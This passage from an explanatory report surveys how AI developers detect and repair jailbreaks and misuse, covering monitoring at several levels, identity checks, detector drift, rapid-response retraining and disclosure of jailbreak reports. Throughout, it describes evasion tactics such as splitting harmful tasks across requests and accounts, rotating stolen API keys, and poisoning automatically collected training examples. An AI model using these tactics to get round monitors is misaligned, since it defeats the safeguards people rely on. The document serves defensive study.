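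Limits also miss work that the attacker does elsewhere. Chen and colleagues said that their system could not detect attacks prepared entirely on another model. Someone attacking a language model can likewise experiment on a downloaded model, where nobody counts the failures, and send only the finished prompt to the hosted one. Such prompts often fail to transfer, as Ehghaghi and colleagues found in their simulation, but there may still be too few failures on the hosted model to trigger a ban.

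Someone who copies a published jailbreak may need only one attempt, which is too few to trigger a ban set at ten flags. Rate limits can still restrict how much output the person gets from the model afterwards.

The hardest case is a harmful project split into requests that each look harmless. An attacker might ask for a program that checks whether a website is online, then for a way to run it on several machines, and the next day for help making it faster. If the classifier flags none of these requests, the count stays at zero and lowering the threshold doesn't help. The developer needs a record of the account's earlier requests, as with the split jobs that Talos found.

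### Identity checks and vetted access

Bans work better when a new account is hard to get. If an identity check increased the time needed to replace an account from two hours to ten, the attacker in the worked case would need 690 hours instead of 138. A check can also stop a banned person from coming back under the same name.

Anthropic began introducing identity checks in 2026 for certain capabilities and for some routine account reviews. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the user needs a physical government photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also have to give their registration details. The company Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can look at them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't use them to train models.

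TechRadar reported in April 2026 that some users still feared, despite these promises, that their data might be stored and used for other purposes. The check also links a legal name to an account that may contain questions about the user's health, money or politics. Scrambled identifiers like those OpenAI asks companies for are less intrusive, but they only let OpenAI recognise a returning user, not learn who that user is.

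People without a suitable ID or a phone with a camera cannot pass the identity check. Anthropic refuses digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper documents, so someone whose passport is being replaced cannot pass either. A criminal who can borrow or buy another person's documents may pass more easily than these people.

Providers can also use identity checks to relax safeguards for vetted users with a legitimate need. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, Daybreak, has two levels. OpenAI describes Daybreak Blue as suitable for most security teams, with fewer refusals on some models for defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and gives access to specialised cyber models. Both levels require approval, and users may not resell access or pass it on to their customers.

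An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. A stolen password is useless without the key. But the key adds to the cost, and a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. Red reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, but Blue does not. An independent researcher who has passed every check may therefore still get the standard refusals on that model, while a company's staff can get them lifted.

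Users can also lose approval through no fault of their own. OpenAI has apologised for an error that disrupted some people's Blue access and told those affected to apply again under the current requirements, without guaranteeing that they would get access back. A developer that sets strict limits for the public because professionals can apply for an exemption should count the professionals who fail to get one among its false positives.

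## Monitoring traffic for new attacks

Rate limits and suspensions depend on flags, so they can't stop an attack that raises none. A developer has to look beyond single exchanges to notice such an attack. It also has to keep updating its detectors as attackers change their methods.

### What each level of monitoring can see

A monitor that checks each request separately can miss an attack spread over several requests. Suppose a reader wants the publisher's model to name the murderer. The monitor will detect the question "Who did it?", but the reader could instead ask where each of six suspects was at midnight, and the purpose of those questions is clear only when they are read together. The publisher has to look at the account's history if the reader asks about one suspect a day, and compare accounts if six friends ask about one suspect each.

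| Level | What it can reveal | How soon | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request and its answer | Openly harmful content and familiar jailbreaks | Before or during the answer | Some computation on every exchange |
| One conversation | A harmful task split into innocent-looking steps | Partway through the task | Rereading the conversation as it grows |
| One account | Repeated failures, and tasks spread over several days | Usually after several sessions | Storing each user's history |
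| Whole traffic | Tasks shared between accounts, and jailbreaks that are spreading | Seconds if automated, weeks or months if staff investigate | Storing and comparing everyone's conversations |

Each step down the table also requires the developer to keep and examine more of what people write.

### Following a conversation

A sequential monitor rereads the whole conversation each time a new message arrives. Over a conversation of 40 equally long messages, it reads 820 messages in total instead of 40, unless it can reuse its earlier work.

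Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured what this extra reading achieves. They used 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations in which a user leads an AI agent through a series of small requests. In the harmful ones, the requests look innocent separately but add up to a harmful task. The researchers also checked whether a monitor's first flag was well timed, meaning that it came after the agent's first harmful step but before the agent finished the task. In one conversation, the agent commits to sending a fake login email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a first flag between those messages is well timed.

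The table gives the results for one monitoring model, allowing it to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor does | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's latest message | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything and judges the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out suspicious quotes, then scores them | 93% | 50% |

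A monitor that read the whole conversation caught most of the attacks that the single-message monitor missed. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag could justify watching the conversation more closely, though it is a poor reason to cut someone off. The timing figures are somewhat high because they use the best threshold, chosen after the test results were known. The figures fell by about 12 percentage points on average when thresholds were fixed beforehand.

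A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for blocking. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the conversation turned harmful. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors, because the agent did nothing wrong. But a developer looking for people who are trying to find a jailbreak would want to know about the refused attempts.

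One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools. The researchers also caution that a good score on their benchmark does not show how well a monitor would resist deliberate evasion. Real attackers may therefore be harder to catch.

### Linking accounts by behaviour

An account's history can reveal a purpose that no single request shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two cases of toxin research that the company's biology classifier let through almost entirely. The classifier was designed to allow such research because it can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. Other material the researchers shared with Claude showed that their work belonged to state-supported programmes. Anthropic concludes that developers cannot reliably judge intent in such fields with a classifier alone and also need information about the account and the institution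 behind it.

An account's history is less useful when the attacker is using someone else's account. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use the model. The hacker rotated between keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' normal use. Some customers also have agreements under which Anthropic keeps no record of their conversations. Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements among the ways researchers linked to hostile states get around its controls.

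Attackers with many accounts pose the opposite problem, because each account may look unremarkable. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. At its peak, the operation sent nearly 3 million messages a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages fewer than 860 per account, less than half as many as the busy programmer in the previous section sent.

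Anthropic looks for such networks using signs of irregular activity and metadata, such as how people connect and pay. It tries to trace the accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all of them at once. But when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba operation, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Another case shows why a developer should look for attempts to find a working attack, as well as for the attack itself. An AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's private reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Any one failure might have looked like noise, but together the failures could have given Anthropic a warning before the campaign began. Anthropic doesn't say in its report whether they did.

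Investigators can also use evidence from outside their own service. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that wrote comments and made images for social media. A request for a short comment about electricity prices is harmless by itself, but these accounts wrote their prompts in Chinese, connected through services that hid their location, and repeatedly asked for English comments written as if by Americans. One group also uploaded reports describing its strategy. OpenAI connected the second group to another network on X, partly because accounts from both had quoted the same post within a few hours.

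Such links can be wrong, because colleagues may share an internet connection and a set of prompts, and strangers may copy the same template from a website. OpenAI found that an account in the second group had also posted images used by an earlier operation, but said this was not enough to establish a connection. A developer should therefore investigate when accounts share one feature, but suspend them as a group only when they share several independent ones.

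### What threat reports can and cannot tell other developers

Reports like these let one developer learn from attacks on another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says that attackers seldom stick to one platform and sometimes use several AI models, so each company may see only part of an operation. In October, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, on two more influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian.

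The reports arrive too late to help with a jailbreak that is spreading now. Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted as far back as December 2025. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is or what share of it the company catches. Except for one case of copying, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable models.

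Some of the cases come from sources other than automated monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information as sources of leads.

### Comparing all traffic as it arrives

Investigations can take months, but some comparisons between accounts can happen while a user waits for a response. UK AISI recommends this kind of monitoring in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* because some attacks are hard to stop by checking one exchange at a time.

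Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each new request for suspicion.
2. Software converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and places it with the most similar earlier requests from all accounts.
3. If the new request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.
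4. That model decides whether to allow the new request.

The system compares each request with a summary of each group instead of with every past request, which keeps it fast. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

The researchers tested the system on hacking exercises that an automated attacker had split across several accounts. They hid these attacks in simulated traffic and compared the system with a monitor that checked one conversation at a time.

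| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | All traffic | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | All traffic | 66% | 1.5% |

Comparing accounts clearly helped, but a campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. The attacker might already have had much of the help they needed by then. Real attacks are also likely to be rarer than in this test. The service in the first section had about 10,000 harmless conversations for every attack, and at a 1.5% false positive rate the monitor would wrongly refuse about 15,000 conversations a day. Brown and colleagues found that the system's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

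The researchers also had six people who fully understood the monitor attack it for two months. The testers found ways to scatter related requests among different groups, which delayed the review, and the researchers changed the system in response. The monitor also unexpectedly helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak tend to try variants of it, and the monitor could detect the similarity even when they switched accounts. Attackers who disguise their work well enough can still complete some of it.

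### Summaries of how people use a model

The monitors described so far look for suspicious requests, so someone must already have an idea of what to look for. A developer can also group all conversations by topic and look for anything unexpected. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for this. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, a model gives each group a title and description, and staff browse the results. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or about $490 a day at that price for a service with a million daily conversations.

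In one group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Staff also compared the groups with the output of the company's safety classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and wrongly flagged discussions of Dungeons & Dragons creatures' combat statistics.

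For general research, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts, and a model removes any group whose description still includes private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups. But Clio's design has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from such summaries.

Users get less privacy protection in safety investigations. Anthropic skips those two steps because investigators may need to find a small group of accounts, and it lets a few authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say the company does not automatically ban anyone based on these groups. They also warn that Clio cannot find a single extreme case of misuse, since it only detects patterns across many conversations. It is therefore better at detecting a jailbreak that has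 spread than at catching its first use.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

After monitoring finds a new attack, the developer wants its classifiers to recognise similar ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* measured how much worse a detector performs if nobody updates it. Its dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023.

The harmless queries came from a collection of real chats. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to simulate what attackers might have tried each day. They drew ten jailbreaks a day from a pool of 76, favouring either the most popular ones or those gaining votes fastest. A novice would find the most popular ones first, while a more experienced user might follow those gaining votes fastest. The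 researchers also checked and added about 900 jailbreaks from online forums, and combined nearly every jailbreak with a different harmful request.

They then trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months and averaged about 4%.

### Self-training

The obvious remedy is to have people label new prompts every week and retrain the detector on them, but this is expensive. The researchers found that the detector could supply the labels itself:

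1. People label the first month of prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the developer trains a detector on them.
2. The detector classifies the next week's prompts.
3. The developer treats those classifications as correct and adds them to the training data.
4. The developer retrains the detector on everything collected so far, and uses the new version for the following week.

With weekly self-training, the detector missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks at the same 0.1% false positive rate. Human labels did no better.

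A detector can learn from its own labels. Suppose it scores each prompt between 0 and 1 and labels anything above 0.5 a jailbreak. A new variant of a familiar jailbreak scores 0.7, so the detector labels it correctly, and retraining on that label leads it to associate the variant's unfamiliar wording with jailbreaks. Next month's variant, which might have scored 0.4 with the original detector, now scores 0.6. The detector can keep up with new variants as long as each change is small enough for the current version to label the variant correctly.

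If the detector misses a completely new kind of jailbreak, the same process reinforces the mistake. For example, the detector might give the new jailbreak a score of 0.1 and label it harmless. Retraining on that label then makes the detector more confident that such prompts are harmless.

Self-training failed when the detector started with only one week of human labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate.

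| Retraining | Using its own labels | Using human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Every week | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Every month | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 3.7% | 0.3% |

Here self-training was worse than leaving the detector alone, and longer gaps made it worse still. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training reduced misses from 4.5% to 2.7%, but retraining every two months made no difference. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

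Another attempt to save money failed. The researchers began with a full month of human labels but retrained only on the half of each week's prompts that the detector was least certain about. Misses at the 1% rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly more than with no retraining. The detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is uncertain about, and without the easy examples there is less correct data to outweigh those mistakes.

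A developer who uses self-training therefore needs an independent check on the detector. People could label a small random sample of prompts each week, including some that the detector called harmless, and the developer could hold back a new version of the detector if it does worse on that sample than the old one. Because attacks are rare, a small random sample may contain few of them, so the developer should also add suspicious cases found by other methods.

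### Testing a suspected jailbreak on other questions

The researchers proposed one such method, which they call active monitoring. It ignores what a jailbreak looks like and tests what it does:

1. An automated moderation tool checks the model's answers, and only exchanges with a harmful answer go further.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request that came with it.
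3. The system attaches the suspected jailbreak to ten known harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

The variety of questions matters because the test model sometimes ignores the new question and answers the original one again. If the original question was about violence, ten harmful answers to it would look like ten successes but count as only one kind of harm.

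Active monitoring needs no labelled examples or training, and its accuracy stayed constant over the period. It did worse on familiar jailbreaks than the self-trained detector, as the table shows.

| Method | Missed at 0.1% false positives | Missed at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained once, on the first month | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Detector retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |
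| Active monitoring, counting only jailbreaks that got a harmful answer | Not reported | 4.1% |
| Active monitoring, counting all attempts | Not reported | 18.5% |

The second column allows ten times as many false alarms as the first. The 4.1% figure also comes from an easier task than the detector's, because active monitoring ignores jailbreaks that fail.

Active monitoring did much better than the self-trained detector on two automated attack methods, AutoDAN and GCG, that were not in the data. Among the prompts that obtained harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG attacks, while the detector caught 10% and 14%. Because active monitoring still missed many attacks, it is more useful for alerting staff to new techniques than for blocking them.

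It also misses jailbreaks that work on fewer than five kinds of harm, which matters more now than in 2023. It would miss one that works on nearly every hacking question but nothing else, although that jailbreak would be universal by Cunningham and colleagues' definition. It would probably also miss the false claims of permission that Talos found, because "this is my own server" is no reason to answer a question about poisons. A developer could adapt the method by using ten questions from one domain, but would then need another way to recognise answers that merely repeat the original topic.

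### How far the 2023 results apply today

People wrote every jailbreak in the main dataset by hand, and each one fits in a single message and works on many requests. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who did know could look for wording that the detector mislabels as harmless, and self-training would then reinforce the error.

How the researchers built the dataset may also have made the change look slower than it was. They drew about 3,000 examples from 76 jailbreaks, so each appeared about 40 times on average, and popular older jailbreaks kept their votes and stayed in circulation. A detector that learned to recognise a jailbreak one week would often encounter it again the next. Attackers who develop new techniques in private would give the detector fewer chances to learn.

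Newer research has not yet replaced these figures. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, published in October 2026, cites *JailbreaksOverTime* as evidence that detectors deteriorate. It proposes a detector that monitors the stream of attacks as a whole and signals when the attacks have changed enough to need a closer look or a recalibration. A developer could use this signal to decide when to stop trusting self-training and ask people for new labels.

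Malware detectors also go out of date. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained one on the first three months of a collection of files from 2019 and 2020 and tested it on each later month. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the detector caught 70% to 96% of their files, compared with 97% to 99% for known families. The threshold was meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but it flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Retraining every month kept the false alarm rate below 0.2% in all but one month.

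The same can happen to a jailbreak detector when its users change, even if the attacks stay the same. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on one collection of harmless prompts may produce a very different false positive rate on real conversations. A developer can catch this early by tracking how many alerts each threshold produces and having someone read a sample of them every week.

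## Fixing a weakness once it is found

A developer that finds or hears of a working jailbreak can quickly block its exact wording, but this rarely helps for long because the next user only has to change a few words. A lasting fix has to cover versions that nobody has tried yet without turning away harmless users.

### From report to repair

Suppose a reader tells the publisher of detective novels that the model names the murderer when asked to write the programme for a stage version of the book. The publisher could handle the report like this:

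1. Confirm it. Staff repeat the request several times, because the model's answers vary, and try it on other novels to see whether the jailbreak is universal.
2. Generate variants. A language model writes hundreds of similar requests about other novels. It also writes harmless lookalikes, such as requests for a programme that lists only the cast.
3. Update the classifier. Engineers retrain it on both sets together with its earlier training data, so that it doesn't forget older jailbreaks.
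4. Test for false positives. Staff run the old and new versions on ordinary conversations and read the ones that only the new version flags.
5. Release in stages. The new version first reads live conversations without blocking anything, which engineers call shadow mode. It then blocks requests from 1% of readers, and finally from everyone.
6. Keep a way back. The old version stays ready, so that staff can return to it if complaints rise.
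7. Retest with new variants. Someone who hasn't seen the training examples writes fresh ones, and staff also rerun the old jailbreaks.

The false positive test needs a large sample. Suppose the new version flags nothing extra in 300 harmless conversations. By the rule of three, which FAR.AI used to estimate the cost of jailbreaks that nobody had found, the new version could still raise the false positive rate by up to one percentage point, or 10,000 more false alarms a day on a service with a million daily conversations. With 30,000 conversations and no extra flags, that upper limit falls to 100 a day.

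Going back to the old classifier also reopens the jailbreak, so the publisher should keep a crude block on the reported wording until the new version has proved reliable.

### Learning from one example

In November 2024, Peng and colleagues tested how well a developer could adapt a defence to a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one or a few examples. They called this approach rapid response.

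The researchers simulated attackers with six known strategies. One strategy used a second model to rewrite a request until it worked, and another spread the request over a conversation. The other four hid the request in a larger task, encoded it, filled the prompt with examples of compliance, or asked the model to relax its rules. For each strategy they also prepared an altered version, to imitate an attacker who adjusts a jailbreak after a repair. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each with a classifier that read the user's prompt.

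All five repair methods used the results of what the researchers call jailbreak proliferation. The researchers gave a language model one successful jailbreak and asked it to summarise the strategy, then write a jailbreak in the same style for a different harmful request. They did this about 1,000 times per strategy.

| Method | What it does with the examples | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the classifier | Best on both the original and the altered attacks |
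| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns to block | Strong on the original attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding | Turns prompts into lists of numbers and trains a simple classifier on them | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks alongside each prompt | Lost less on altered attacks than regex or embedding |
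| Defence prompt | Adds a protective passage to the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on altered attacks than on the originals |

Given one example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on the altered versions. For every 500 attacks that succeeded before the repair, about 2 of the same kind or 32 of the altered kind would still succeed.

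The gap probably comes from how the researchers generated the variants. The language model kept the example's disguise and changed the harmful request, so the classifier learned to recognise that disguise across many requests. An altered version changes the disguise, for instance by switching to another code. The researchers also chose the alterations in advance. A determined attacker who could probe the repaired classifier would keep adjusting until something worked, so a 15-fold reduction is probably optimistic in that case.

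Training on more varied examples made the fine-tuned classifier much better at stopping attacks. Without any generated variants, attacks of both kinds combined succeeded 12% of the time. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The researchers kept the training sets the same size by repeating examples, so the improvement did not come from more training data. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants lowered the success rate by about another 40%.

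All five methods made the systems refuse more harmless prompts, though the researchers considered the increases acceptable. Guard fine-tuning caused the smallest increase, partly because the researchers had set its threshold to match the original refusal rate. They suspect that the classifier also benefited because its harmless training prompts and the test prompts both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Guard fine-tuning might cause more false alarms on traffic unlike WildChat.

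This approach assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack after the model has answered. A slow, expensive check might do this overnight. In the experiment, another language model did the checking, and the researchers treated its judgements as correct. A real developer can't be sure that they are. The false claims of permission that Talos found look like ordinary work, and if nobody notices that one has succeeded, the developer has no example to learn from. Peng and colleagues also say that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can cause great harm.

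### A pipeline borrowed from malware defence

Peng and colleagues tested the middle of the repair process but not how a company would find new attacks or release updates safely. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, cite their work and describe a system at Cisco that covers the whole process. They borrowed its design from malware defence. Antivirus companies can't guarantee to stop every new virus, so they also have to detect new ones and send out updates quickly.

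The system has three parts. The threat-intelligence platform searches research papers and security feeds every night for new attacks, and analysts add what they find elsewhere. Software then gives each report a priority from 0 to 5:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3.

T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the models it affects, S the credibility of the source and E how easily people could carry out and detect the attack. If T is 5 and M and E are both 4, a report from a weak source (S = 2) scores 3.7, while the same report from an excellent source scores 4.7. Papers that have not been peer-reviewed get a lower S, partly because some of their attacks are only theoretical.

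An analyst reviews the high-scoring reports and may write a signature, a rule that blocks text containing certain patterns. Cisco writes its signatures for YARA, a tool that security teams originally used to identify malicious software. The team also applies the new technique to a list of harmful requests to produce training data, much as jailbreak proliferation does. The signature protects customers while the team retrains the classifier on this data. Peng and colleagues' results with regex suggest that such a rule will stop close copies but miss many altered versions, so it can't replace retraining.

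The data platform collects prompts, labels and the decisions of current and upcoming classifiers in one place. Labels on harmless prompts have to be extremely accurate. If people have mislabelled 1% of the harmless prompts as attacks, the developer can't use the labels to check whether a classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%.

Cisco's release platform installs each new version beside the old one and never edits a running version, so staff can compare the two on the same prompts and switch back at once. Cisco runs each new signature on every stored prompt and in a trial environment before releasing it gradually to customers. Updating a classifier takes days to weeks, because retraining can change its decisions on prompts unrelated to the attack. The team checks the false positive rate, the share of attacks caught and the total number of flags, then runs the new version in shadow mode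 before moving customers over. Swanda and colleagues justify this caution by pointing to security companies whose faulty updates broke their customers' systems.

The paper is good evidence of what a repair process needs, but it gives no figures for how many attacks the system catches or how much sooner it catches them.

### Repairs within a day

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, do give such figures for a similar system at the Chinese security company Sangfor. Previously the company's staff needed 40 to 90 hours to adapt its classifier to a new threat, and managed three or four threats a month. The automated system takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Between April and June 2026 it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language in which the models that write the training data were too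 weak, and staff then took over.

Staff start each repair by confirming the threat, describing it and supplying at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, the harmless half uses the same disguise as the attacks to help reduce false positives. In one case, before the update, the classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts in a test but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. After the update, it caught 98% of the harmful prompts and flagged under 2% of the harmless ones.

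The system keeps every example that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones. It trains a new classifier from the beginning on the data from all rounds so far, which protects earlier repairs and prevents one bad update from affecting the next. It then decides what to do using the F1 score, a measure that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms:

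- At 95% or more on the new threat, with no earlier threat down by more than 5 points, it releases the classifier.
- Below 90% on the new threat, it generates new training data.
- In all other cases, it runs an extra stage of training and tests the classifier again.

This rule guards against forgetting. After six rounds, the classifier's scores had risen on five of six general safety tests and fallen by only 0.2 points on the sixth. But a classifier with an F1 score of 95% can still produce many false positives. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a classifier that caught every attack and flagged 10% of the harmless prompts would pass. A developer should therefore set a separate limit on false positives in ordinary traffic.

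The 16 to 24 hours start only when staff begin to confirm the threat. If a jailbreak has been in use for two weeks by then, a 24-hour repair makes the exposure window at least 15 days. Repair time is therefore only part of the calculation explained in the section on deciding whether the time bought is enough. The system so far handles only single messages and exchanges, not longer conversations.

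Other systems are designed to reduce human involvement further. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, it detected nothing unusual and never updated. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches the web for new jailbreaks and adds the attacks it misses to a store of known ones. The system reached an average detection score of 0.800 after feedback from 90 attack prompts.

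Automatic collection gives attackers a chance to plant false examples. They could make the classifier block ordinary users by getting harmless prompts labelled as attacks, or make it let attacks through by getting them labelled as harmless. Ming and colleagues keep the human check at the start of each round for this reason, although it takes time.

### Where reports come from

Sangfor learns about new attacks from customers, its own testers, research papers and security forums. A bank, for example, noticed that the classifier was letting through requests for help with gambling. The developers of the leading models also rely on outside researchers, who often find jailbreaks that monitoring has missed. Some of these researchers take part in bug bounties, but others have nowhere to send what they find.

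Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticised this system in August 2026. As described earlier, most leading developers have no specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Even the two that do, OpenAI and Anthropic, accept weapons-related jailbreaks only from researchers admitted to a bounty programme who have signed its non-disclosure agreement. Looking for jailbreaks can also violate a company's terms of use, and promises not to pursue security researchers may not cover this work.

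The agreements can also slow repairs at other companies. A universal jailbreak often works on several developers' models, but the agreements don't clearly allow the finder to warn anyone except the company running the programme. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally kept a flaw private for a few months while the maker fixed it, but could tell other affected parties in the meantime. One possible participant in OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 wrote online that the work was "very much within my areas of interest" but that signing such an agreement was a lot to ask.

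Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by rules they don't publish. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and has personal contacts at others, but the two write that companies still dispute how serious its findings are and decide alone when to fix the weaknesses. Much of this evidence comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own experience, and nobody has published enough graded reports to show how often companies underrate jailbreaks. Publishing the grading rules would let outsiders check the grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, with public statistics on how often a company overrules the expert.

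One newer channel avoids several of these problems. Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's openness to government pressure after the suspension of Fable 5, since Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks remains closed. Anthropic has also proposed a scale for the severity of hacking jailbreaks, which the next section describes.

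A shared reporting channel may also be possible. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated fixes for software flaws across companies since 1988. The tool will help only if AI developers respond to the reports.

### Why developers keep jailbreaks secret

The best reason for secrecy is that anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would still bar researchers from publishing full prompts and harmful answers, but they object to secrecy that continues after the repair. A developer could reply that an old jailbreak still gives attackers a starting point, and the weaker results on altered attacks in Peng and colleagues' study support that concern. This is a reason to withhold the prompt, but not the date of the report, the jailbreak's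 severity or the time the repair took.

Google gives a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty. In October 2025 it launched a programme that pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks. Google says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and encourages people to report them through the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One lets a user mark an answer as unsafe but doesn't acknowledge the report or let the user track it. Another is a legal complaint form, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Neither has a place to describe a technique that works on many requests.

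The two writers reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both sides are partly right. Sangfor's repairs took about a day each, but they adjusted a classifier to particular threats and did not remove the underlying weakness in language models. Removing it may well take years. Google still needs examples for quicker repairs, so its argument doesn't justify making examples hard to submit.

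Legal risk may also discourage developers from keeping good records. A company that acknowledges a report and then fails to act creates evidence that a victim could use in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives companies a reason not to answer reports, though they don't show that any company has ignored reports because of it.

Similar fears limit what developers tell each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists regulatory penalties, loss of competitive advantage and legal liability among the reasons companies withhold information. In March 2025 the forum's members signed a voluntary agreement meant to reduce these risks. The agreement covers jailbreaks and other serious weaknesses, and recipients may use the information only for safety and security. As of May 2026 the participants were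 Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They did not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's tests. The forum plans to invite other leading developers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions that members have shared whole collections of jailbreaks and used them to improve their safeguards. It gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how quickly a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already said that the details of how the agreement was used were unclear.

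### What victims do with an attack they have seen

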